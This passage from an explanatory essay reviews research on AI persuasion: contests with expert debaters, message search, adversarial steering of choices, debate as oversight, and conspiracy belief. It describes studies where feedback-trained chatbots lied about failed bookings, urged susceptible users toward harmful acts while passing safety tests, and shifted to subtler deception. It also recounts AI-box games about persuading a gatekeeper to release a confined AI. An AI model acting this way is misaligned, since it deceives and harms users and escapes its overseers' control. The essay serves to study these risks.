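Lin and colleagues also compared 27 strategies that the chatbots used. Vargiu and Nai report that supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, ahead of emotional appeals and calls to vote. Researchers on both projects found that factual arguments persuade, but neither result shows that AI is better at making them than a person.

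### Contests with skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that directly in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, publishing their methods and planned main analyses in advance. An early version of the paper appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and they later revised its figures and title.

In the first three studies, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The researchers didn't tell them which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to argue from information. The human persuaders formed five groups, the last of which consisted of debaters who returned after coaching:

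| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers without preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
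| 43 coached debaters | Eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over coached debaters comes from a comparison within one study. Its lead over the debaters before coaching, calculated the same way, was 6.0 points.

The debaters had many advantages. They chose the ten proposals by vote, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to AI. Even so, among people who started out against the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

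Human persuaders in the same group differed little in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person in the first two studies, counting the coached debaters twice, which gave 318 estimates. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. Across groups, they estimated the standard deviation between individual persuaders at 0.7 points. Before coaching, the elite debaters' results varied no more than chance would produce.

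Those estimates are imprecise because each debater held only about 18 conversations. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would move a debater's average by 20/√18, or nearly 5 points. The researchers therefore pulled each estimate towards the group's average, which is sensible but would hide any outstanding individuals. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's by a nominally significant margin, and chance alone could easily produce more than three. An exceptional persuader might exist, but these studies provide no evidence of one. They did not include salespeople, negotiators, politicians or anyone the listener already knew and trusted.

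### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

People can learn from playing board games against a superior AI. To see whether persuaders can learn from AI too, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 returning debaters a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's opinion. They could also pick any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written instead.

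After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). They had apparently noticed what the AI was doing, but they couldn't write nearly as much or make nearly as many claims themselves.

Before coaching, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues call the rate at which a persuader produces text its throughput. To find out how much throughput mattered, they made some of the AIs match the debaters' length and speed, replying in about 51 words after about 92 seconds.

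Language models are unreliable at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target each day:

ℓ = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

where ℓ is the length to request, E is the debaters' average, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, the researchers would ask for 42 in the second half to bring the average to 51. In the end, the slowed AI's replies averaged 55 words.

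The slowed AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. AI at full speed was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed version. People stayed for just as many exchanges with the slowed AI, so it didn't lose its lead because they left early. Multiplying the average number of exchanges by the average length of a reply gives about 1,900 words per conversation for AI at full speed, 350 for the slowed AI and 280 for the coached debaters.

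The result supports the argument that limits on speakers have held human persuaders back, but the limit here was partly typing speed. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak several times faster. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs might do better. AI would lose much of its speed advantage in spoken conversation, since it would have to talk at a pace people can follow.

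### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think that throughput matters because of claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Their explanation has three steps:

1. An AI can write far more text in a conversation than a person can type.
2. It uses the extra text to make more claims.
3. The larger number of claims shifts the listener's opinion further.

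The experiment shows the first two steps directly. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The evidence for the third step is less direct. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with different AI models, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between AI and human persuaders.

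People's ratings of their conversation partners support the same conclusion. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well people felt understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and people found the slowed AI more human. In the *Science* experiments, where the researchers assigned the instructions at random, instructions that produced more claims tended to produce larger shifts in opinion, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

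The relationship can't be quite as simple as more claims, more persuasion. AI at full speed made about three times as many claims as the slowed AI and shifted opinion by 4.2 points more, which works out at roughly 2.6 points for each doubling. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, so they went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. At 2.6 points per doubling, this should have made them 1.6 points more persuasive, and the measured gain of 1.0 is compatible with that. But the slowed AI still made far more claims than the coached debaters, and its expected lead over them would be

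2.6 × log₂(12/4.6) ≈ 3.6 points

when in fact it had no lead. The coached debaters must have persuaded people in some other way as well, or chosen better claims. On these figures AI won by quantity and got less out of each claim than the debaters did.

A correlation across 13 groups also can't show that the claims caused the persuasion. Only four of the groups had human persuaders, so a close fit among those rests on four data points. Groups that made more claims also differed in length, speed and the model behind them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effect followed the number of claims more closely than the number of words, which is some evidence that the claims mattered, but nobody randomly assigned the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The test with the slowed AI changed length and speed together, so it can't separate the effect of saying less from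 that of replying slowly.

Even if claims do cause the shift, they might do so in several ways. Each claim might strengthen the case a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them individually. This last possibility would be the most worrying, because an AI could then persuade people with weak or irrelevant claims. Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. Whether the claims also need to be true is a separate question.

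Other factors mattered less. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### From opinions to donations

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus after the conversation and could donate any part of it to the charity. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

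Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI increased both the share of people who donated and the amount that donors gave. People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

The result makes it harder to dismiss AI's lead as people telling researchers what they want to hear. But people were deciding what to do with money they had just received, and £1 is a small sum. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium. On a doorstep, a professional fundraiser has a voice and a face, and the doorstep charity experiment described earlier suggests that people find it harder to refuse someone in person.

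### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everybody again. In the first three studies, 2,782 people rated the same policy proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations:

| Persuader | Immediately | After 5 to 10 months | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

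AI had lost about 85% of its effect, and its lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points, which was still statistically significant. About four and a half months after the fourth study, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and many people did not respond. But people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person, and the result held after several corrections for the missing responses. A lasting shift of 2 points after a single conversation is unusual for human persuasion. The uncertainty is wide enough, though, that AI may simply have a larger initial effect, rather than retaining a larger share of it than people do.

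Earlier follow-ups suggest that most of the fading happens quickly. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 1% would remain after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 14%, usually after more than five months. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the effect may last much longer than the rest.

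### How the five regularities hold up

Of the regularities found in human persuasion, the small size of average effects has held up least well with AI. AI shifted opinion on British policy proposals by about 13 points, roughly ten times the effect that Coppock and colleagues measured for presidential advertisements. The setting explains a good part of this difference. In the same experiments, random online workers with no training or preparation shifted opinion by 4.7 points, about four times the effect of the advertisements. Measured effects are evidently much larger when a persuader has someone's attention for a quarter of an hour, the subject is one they may not have thought much about, and they are asked for their opinion straight afterwards. AI's effect in that setting was between 1.4 and 2.7 times that of the human persuaders, depending on the group. In an American presidential race,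 where the human evidence for small effects was strongest, AI moved preferences by only 2 or 3 points.

The results confirm that persuasion by both AI and people fades. They also mostly support the claim that persuasion's effect depends on what listeners already believe. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The lead was also larger among people who disagreed at the start, perhaps partly because they had more room to move on the scale. Still, nearly half of the people who disagreed with the AI at the start changed sides.

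None of these experiments tested whether rival messages cancel out, because nobody argued the other side afterwards. A persuader that succeeds by producing more material may have little advantage over a rival that can produce just as much, but this is a guess.

The researchers also paid participants for their attention, so AI did not have to compete for it. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were volunteers from an online panel who earned about £12 an hour, and many took part several times. AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, but none of the 49 consisted of people who would refuse to talk to a stranger about politics. If a single conversation has a lasting effect of only 2 points, AI's influence will depend heavily on how often people have such conversations, and no experiment has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

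## Could AI find ways of influencing people that no human has found?

AI beat the elite debaters with the kind of facts and arguments that people already use, mostly by writing more of them. Finding a method that nobody has used would be a different advantage, and it would most likely come from search. The system generates many candidate messages, predicts how people will respond to each one, and sends the one with the best predicted response. This takes much less understanding of the audience than skilled persuaders rely on, because neither the system nor its operator has to know why the message works.

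### What search can gain

If the effects of messages follow a bell curve, the expected gain over sending a random candidate is

gain = r × σ × E[max of n]

where n is the number of candidates, σ is the standard deviation of their true effects (how much the messages differ in persuasiveness), and r is the correlation between predicted and true effects. The last term, E[max of n], is how many standard deviations above average the highest of n random draws tends to be. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. A message that comes top usually owes part of its high prediction to error, and multiplying by r corrects for that.

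If σ is 1 point, search gains this many points:

| Candidates | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Generating more candidate messages soon stops helping much. A system with 1,000 candidates gains more by doubling the accuracy of its predictor than by generating a thousand times as many messages. And if messages hardly differ in persuasiveness, as Coppock and colleagues found for presidential advertisements, σ is small and even a system with a perfect predictor gains little by choosing the best one.

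The reward model in the *Science* experiments is a real example of such a search. It added 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for commercial ones. If the system had chosen among 12 drafts only once per conversation, r × σ would have been about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the commercial ones. These figures are rough because the system chose again at every turn, but they suggest ordinary gains.

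The formula would badly underestimate what search can find if a few messages were far stronger than a bell curve predicts. Suppose one message in 10,000 shifts opinion by 20 points. Someone who drafts 100 messages has a 1% chance of writing one that strong, while a system that generates 50,000 has a chance of over 99%. The case for undiscovered methods of influence depends largely on whether such messages exist.

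The system would also have to recognise the message when it appeared. A predictor trained on ordinary messages may rate it as average, because nothing in the training data resembled it. Search also tends to pick out the predictor's mistakes, since a message that the predictor badly overrates will often rank first. The ordinary language models that Moore and colleagues used as listeners would mislead a search in this way, because repetition alone swayed them.

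Testing the candidates on people avoids both problems but requires many participants. Trying 10,000 messages on ten people each would take 100,000 participants, more than the *Science* experiments had. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a test. People have tried a huge number of sermons, slogans and sales pitches without finding one that works on nearly everybody, which is some evidence that no very strong message exists among the kinds people write. It is weaker evidence about messages that no person would think of writing.

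### Steering choices in simple games

The clearest demonstrations that a program can discover influence for itself come from laboratory games. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, worked in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network on records of people playing a game, until it could predict people's next choices.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the first network towards a chosen goal.
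3. They set the adversary on new human players.

Practising on a model meant that the adversary could make far more attempts than human volunteers would have had time for.

In one game, people chose between two squares 100 times, and some choices earned a reward. An AI adversary was trained on a model of human choices to steer people toward one square, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each. People chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% in simulation, so most of what the adversary learned from the model also worked on people.

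The adversary did this through timing. It rewarded the target square early, until the player had settled on it. Then it placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it. If a player tended to return to the target after trying the other square without reward, the adversary put a reward behind the other square on the next turn, when the player would miss it. These tactics were specific to human learners. Against a standard learning algorithm, the adversary trained for people achieved only 55.2%.

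A second game asked people to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. In the third game, people invested money with the adversary over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to maximise its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. When they trained it to equalise earnings, it narrowed the gap between the players.

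Although nobody programmed these strategies, one of them, repaying generously and then keeping the money, is an old confidence trick. The way the adversary timed rewards in the first game is less familiar, though people could understand it once they saw it. The adversary also controlled the rewards, which put it in a much stronger position than if it could only send messages.

The two-square game came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether quantitative models influence choices better than general psychological principles do. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes the competition, in which 3,521 people each faced one algorithm. One of the algorithms, RaCaS, used rules that a person could apply by hand. It rewarded the target side at gradually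 lengthening intervals and broke off the pattern when people chose the other side.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) offers some evidence that models learned from data find weaknesses that psychological theory misses. In the study, an AI assistant left its human team alone for ten rounds, then tried to lower the team's score for the next 15. One version planned its attacks with a cognitive model, and the other used a machine-learning model fitted to data. The second version did significantly more damage, and the effect of the first could have been due to chance. The study had only 25 teams, so the comparison needs repeating, but it fits the idea that an AI doesn't need a good theory of people to exploit them.

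### Images that sway perception

Human perception may have weaknesses that nobody would find by introspection. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network mistake a bear for a truck, while people still see a bear. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that such changes also bias people who see the picture very briefly.

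Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture, one of them altered to make neural networks more likely to classify it as, for example, a cat. They then asked which version looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. People chose the altered version about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance.

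Stronger changes had larger effects, but even the weakest had an effect. When no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, people followed the change on 52% of trials and a neural network did so on 85.3%. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

This is the best example of influence that no human could have designed by hand. The effect is very weak, and it appeared only because the question gave people no other basis for choosing. No participant with unlimited time to look at a picture of a dog became convinced that it was a cat. The result also doesn't show that text has hidden features of this kind. A changed word is usually easy to notice, unlike a pixel changed by 2 out of 255.

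### Models rewarded by their users

A chatbot can learn to manipulate users from a reward that its developers meant to measure quality. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to earn approval from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made the model more likely to give the replies that users liked and less likely to give those they disliked.

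In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, it acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and learned to encourage them to act on those temptations when they rewarded it for doing so.

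The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to identify these users by their backgrounds and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. On standard tests for toxicity and [sycophancy](#), it scored no worse than before training.

Experiments that report only average effects could easily miss manipulation that targets a small number of people. If a chatbot shifted 2% of its users by 50 points and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 1 point. Personalising arguments has made them only slightly more persuasive across whole populations, but a system that has learned whom to manipulate can do serious harm without raising the average much.

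Williams and colleagues also found the behaviour hard to train away. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations often helped. In the booking setting, though, this led the chatbot to stop lying about successful bookings and instead steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what the susceptible ones would reward. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how many real users are like them. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was unstable and produced no more harm than training on short ones.

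A later paper, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), did include real people. A model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 personas chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. In the most developed version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message. Sales pitches from a Llama model trained this way beat those from the untrained model in 55.9% of simulated contests. Real people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the simulated audience was a good guide to real preferences in this case.

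In most of El and Zou's comparisons, competition for approval increased harmful content. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, although the model was instructed to be truthful. On social media, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Exaggerating a product's virtues is not a new technique, however, and participants said only which description would make them more likely to buy.

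Searching over messages has so far mostly turned up tactics that people already use, namely lying, flattery and exaggeration. This may be partly because language models learn to write from human text, so most of the candidate messages they generate resemble something a person might have written. Training that rewards results over many rounds could move models further from human writing, but these experiments were short and used small models.

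### What counts as superpersuasion

People disagree about whether much stronger influence is possible, and the two sides often mean different things by "superpersuasion". Some include bribery, blackmail, deception and even drugs. Under this broader definition, an AI with money or somebody's secrets would hardly need to be eloquent, since bribes and threats often work. Others mean a normal conversation that ends with the listener agreeing. Some sceptics argue against a more extreme claim, that an AI could convince anyone of anything.

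Someone who thinks talk alone is weak and someone who fears blackmail may appear to disagree even when they expect the same events. The record of campaigns and advertising shows how people respond to communication, but offers little evidence about how they respond to payment or threats. Deception is harder to classify because it works through communication, but does so by misleading people about their reasons.

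### The case for a high limit

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among six abilities that could give an advanced AI great power. An AI that greatly outperformed people at it could recruit human supporters, influence governments, or persuade the people confining it to let it out.

Human persuaders offer some support for this view. Cult leaders and confidence tricksters have led some people to give up their savings or their families, though each succeeds with only a few of the people they meet. An AI that could imitate whichever persuader suited each listener might surpass them all without inventing any new technique. But Hackenburg and colleagues found little difference in skill between human persuaders in the same group, which is evidence against there being much exceptional skill to imitate, at least for short text conversations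 with strangers. Cult leaders usually have months to persuade their followers, and often control where those followers live and whom they see.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, tried to show with a role-playing game that an AI could persuade a person to release it from confinement. He played an AI locked inside a computer, and the gatekeeper was a volunteer who was sure that nothing would persuade them to release it. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, and the AI player could not offer real-world rewards. Yudkowsky won both of his games in 2002. He later played three more for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

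The games show that some people who are confident they can't be persuaded are wrong. They don't show how often, since three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The volunteers also came from a small group interested in the subject. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell whether the gatekeepers yielded to an argument, to pressure, or to the thought that losing would draw attention to a danger they took seriously. Because a person played the AI, the games don't measure how much more persuasive than people a machine could be.

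### The case for a low limit

Sceptics argue that persuasion leaves little room for skill because audiences are unpredictable and resistant. The same speech may succeed or fail depending on the listener's mood and the day's news, and people push back when they notice someone trying to manipulate them. On this view, persuasion is more like noughts and crosses, where two careful players always draw even if one is much cleverer, than like chess, which has many levels of ability.

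On this view, political genius is mostly a matter of being the right person at the right time. Famous leaders typically rose to power once, in one country, and few have repeated the feat in different circumstances. Similarly, once salespeople have a modest level of skill, finding the right customers and approaching many of them may matter more than becoming more skilled. People have also competed to persuade each other for as long as they have had language, so evolution may have brought human persuasion closer to its limit than it has brought human mathematics.

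Noise alone doesn't imply a low limit on how persuasive an AI could be, though. Luck decides most single hands of poker, but skilled players win reliably over thousands of hands, and an AI could have any number of conversations. People's resistance to persuasion is a better argument for a low limit, but it depends on them noticing the attempt. Evolution shaped people to persuade a few others face to face, with no way to compare thousands of drafts.

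### A prediction about self-interest

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They base this prediction on the low-ceiling view. They think that much of the error in forecasting and persuasion comes from chance, which no amount of skill can remove, and that people already perform close to this limit.

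Narayanan and Kapoor stress self-interest because participants in most tests of persuasion lose nothing by being persuaded. Some of the tests they criticise only measured whether people believed a claim. In others, participants were persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Neither kind of test provides much evidence about whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

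Later results have weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning more than their prediction. The AI fundraiser that outdid professional canvassers was asking for part of a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted donations that small. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues came closer to challenging the prediction, because people were paid for correct answers and so earned less when the AI talked them into wrong ones. However, these people thought they were choosing the right answer, and the human persuaders had no special training.

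*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also came closer to the conditions that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. In its experiments in the United States, Britain and India, people made decisions with real stakes in public policy, finance and health, and the researchers measured both what the AI did and how participants acted. A full test of the prediction would need trained human persuaders to attempt the same thing and participants to lose something they cared about.

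Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also imprecise, since they say it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. If slow typing counts as a minor limitation, that result supports the idea that people are near the limit of what can be done with a few hundred words. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, and it mattered a great deal in typed persuasion.

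Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction may also be wrong about forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post, accepts claims that AI systems now beat the best human forecasters. One person told its author that they had beaten the stock market by 25%, and two prediction markets by similar margins. Private claims about profits are weak evidence, because people who lost money are less likely to mention it. If careful tests confirm that AI systems beat the best human forecasters, people were further from the limit in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, which would be a reason to doubt their same assumption about persuasion. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their wider view that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.

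### When a slight advantage is enough

An AI might not need to be far better than people to have a large effect. If it only has to persuade any one of k people, and each agrees with probability p, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An AI looking for a single employee willing to share a password would succeed 63% of the time if it tried 100 people and had a 1% chance with each. Raising the chance per person to 2% would raise that to 87%. Most of its chance of success comes from the number of attempts, and a small gain in skill adds to it.

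The AI is much less likely to succeed when several particular people must all agree. If five officials have to approve a decision and the AI can persuade each of them half the time, it gets all five only 3% of the time. Both calculations assume that people decide independently, but the first person to refuse may warn the others, or the first to agree may help to persuade them.

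## Do truth and people's usual defences hold against an AI persuader?

Some researchers hope that skill at persuasion mostly helps whoever is right, which would make a persuasive AI less of a worry. True positions usually have more and better evidence behind them, so if both sides have equally skilled persuaders, the true side should win more often. Cheap, capable AI would then make people's beliefs more accurate, because it would give every true position a good advocate.

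### What the hopeful claim requires

Let T be the average shift towards the truth when a persuader argues for a true position, and F the average shift away from it when an equally skilled persuader argues for a false one. If a share a of all persuasion is on the true side, the average effect on people's beliefs is

a × T − (1 − a) × F

which is positive when

a > F/(T + F)

If T and F are equal, truth gains ground only when true positions get more than half of the persuasion. If T is twice F, they need more than a third. Doubling everyone's skill doubles both T and F, so the break-even share stays the same and beliefs shift twice as much in the direction they were already moving. Better persuaders therefore help truth only if true positions already get more than the break-even share of persuasion.

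T can be larger than F only if listeners can tell good evidence from bad, at least some of the time, during the conversation. If speakers are willing to invent evidence for a false position and listeners can't detect it, the false side may end up with the better arguments.

### Debates between equally skilled AIs

Debate experiments come closest to the conditions in the claim. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves by having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides which is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI. Researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

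In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, as the hopeful claim predicts.

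Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review later results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and find them mixed. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. In another study, debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at the task. Training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

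Carro and colleagues also ran new experiments with 507 people, on scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, with up to 100 words a turn. People were right 41.3% of the time before they read a debate and 57.6% afterwards, so debate clearly helped, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy made no reliable difference, with 51.3% right before and 48.8% afterwards.

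AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. When groups of near-identical AI judges discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. The pattern reversed in diverse groups.

It is also unclear whether debate would keep working with stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways of testing oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the supervised AI grew stronger.

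### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Most earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs had achieved little. Variations on the experiment have since shown that the conversations worked mainly because of the facts and evidence the AI gave. The evidence also persuaded people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

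Most of those theories were old, and people had already debunked them at length, so the AI had plenty of material. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on theories about two events only days old, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants already suspected a conspiracy. Some talked to a Gemini model instructed to argue against their theory, some read a sheet of 15 facts, and the rest chatted with the AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

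The conversations took about seven minutes. Compared with the cats-and-dogs group, belief fell by 7.0 points out of 100 in the Trump study and 7.5 in the Kirk study. Compared with people who read the fact sheet, it fell by about 6 points. Almost nobody knew anything about the man who shot at Trump, so in that study the AI relied less on facts than usual and more on advising people not to jump to conclusions.

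In these experiments, the AI argued only against conspiracy theories. The results show that it can move people towards the truth, but they give no value for F, so they can't show that truth has an advantage.

### When the AI argues for the wrong answer

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave the first results of the quiz experiment that Liu and colleagues later reported. For each question, the experiment randomly assigned the persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to argue for the right or the wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in either direction.

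Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 points when it argued for right ones. The harm was larger because most people would have been right without help, which left more people for a falsehood to convert. Claude's persuasion rate was 41% (12.2/29.8) among people who would otherwise have been wrong and 22% (15.1/70.2) among those who would have been right. The human persuaders' rates were 26% and 11%. By this measure, truth was roughly twice as persuasive as falsehood with either kind of persuader, probably in part because many of the people who were wrong had only guessed.

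*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion from more equal starting points. In one experiment, participants were about 90% sure of their answers to reasoning questions, and half of those answers were wrong. An adviser then argued for the opposite answer. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when that answer was true and 33% when it was false. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. GPT-5's 15-point advantage for true answers fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference between that advantage and the human advisers' 32-point advantage could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, on questions where participants were unsure of their answers, GPT-4.5 did no better with true answers (76%) than with false ones (82%).

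The human advisers' results suggest that truth may have an advantage partly because people are bad at arguing for something they think is false. The advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected, and best, at 74%, when they argued for a true answer they had at first got wrong. When they argued for their own answers, the gap shrank to 56% for true answers against 43% for false ones. If part of truth's advantage among human persuaders came from the speakers, that part may largely disappear when an AI can argue fluently for anything.

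The largest test again used conspiracy theories. It appears in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the current version of a paper mentioned earlier. The 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The model was allowed to lie in three of the four experiments. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o that researchers had stripped of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily and about as effectively.

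The break-even share puts these results on one scale. T and F are in different units (people who switched answers, points of accuracy, points of belief), but within each row the units cancel out:

| Experiment | Persuader | T | F | Share that truth needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, confident participants | People | 65 | 33 | 34% |
| | GPT-5 | 78 | 63 | 45% |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | People | 7.8 | 7.8 | 50% |
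| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 15.1 | 55% |
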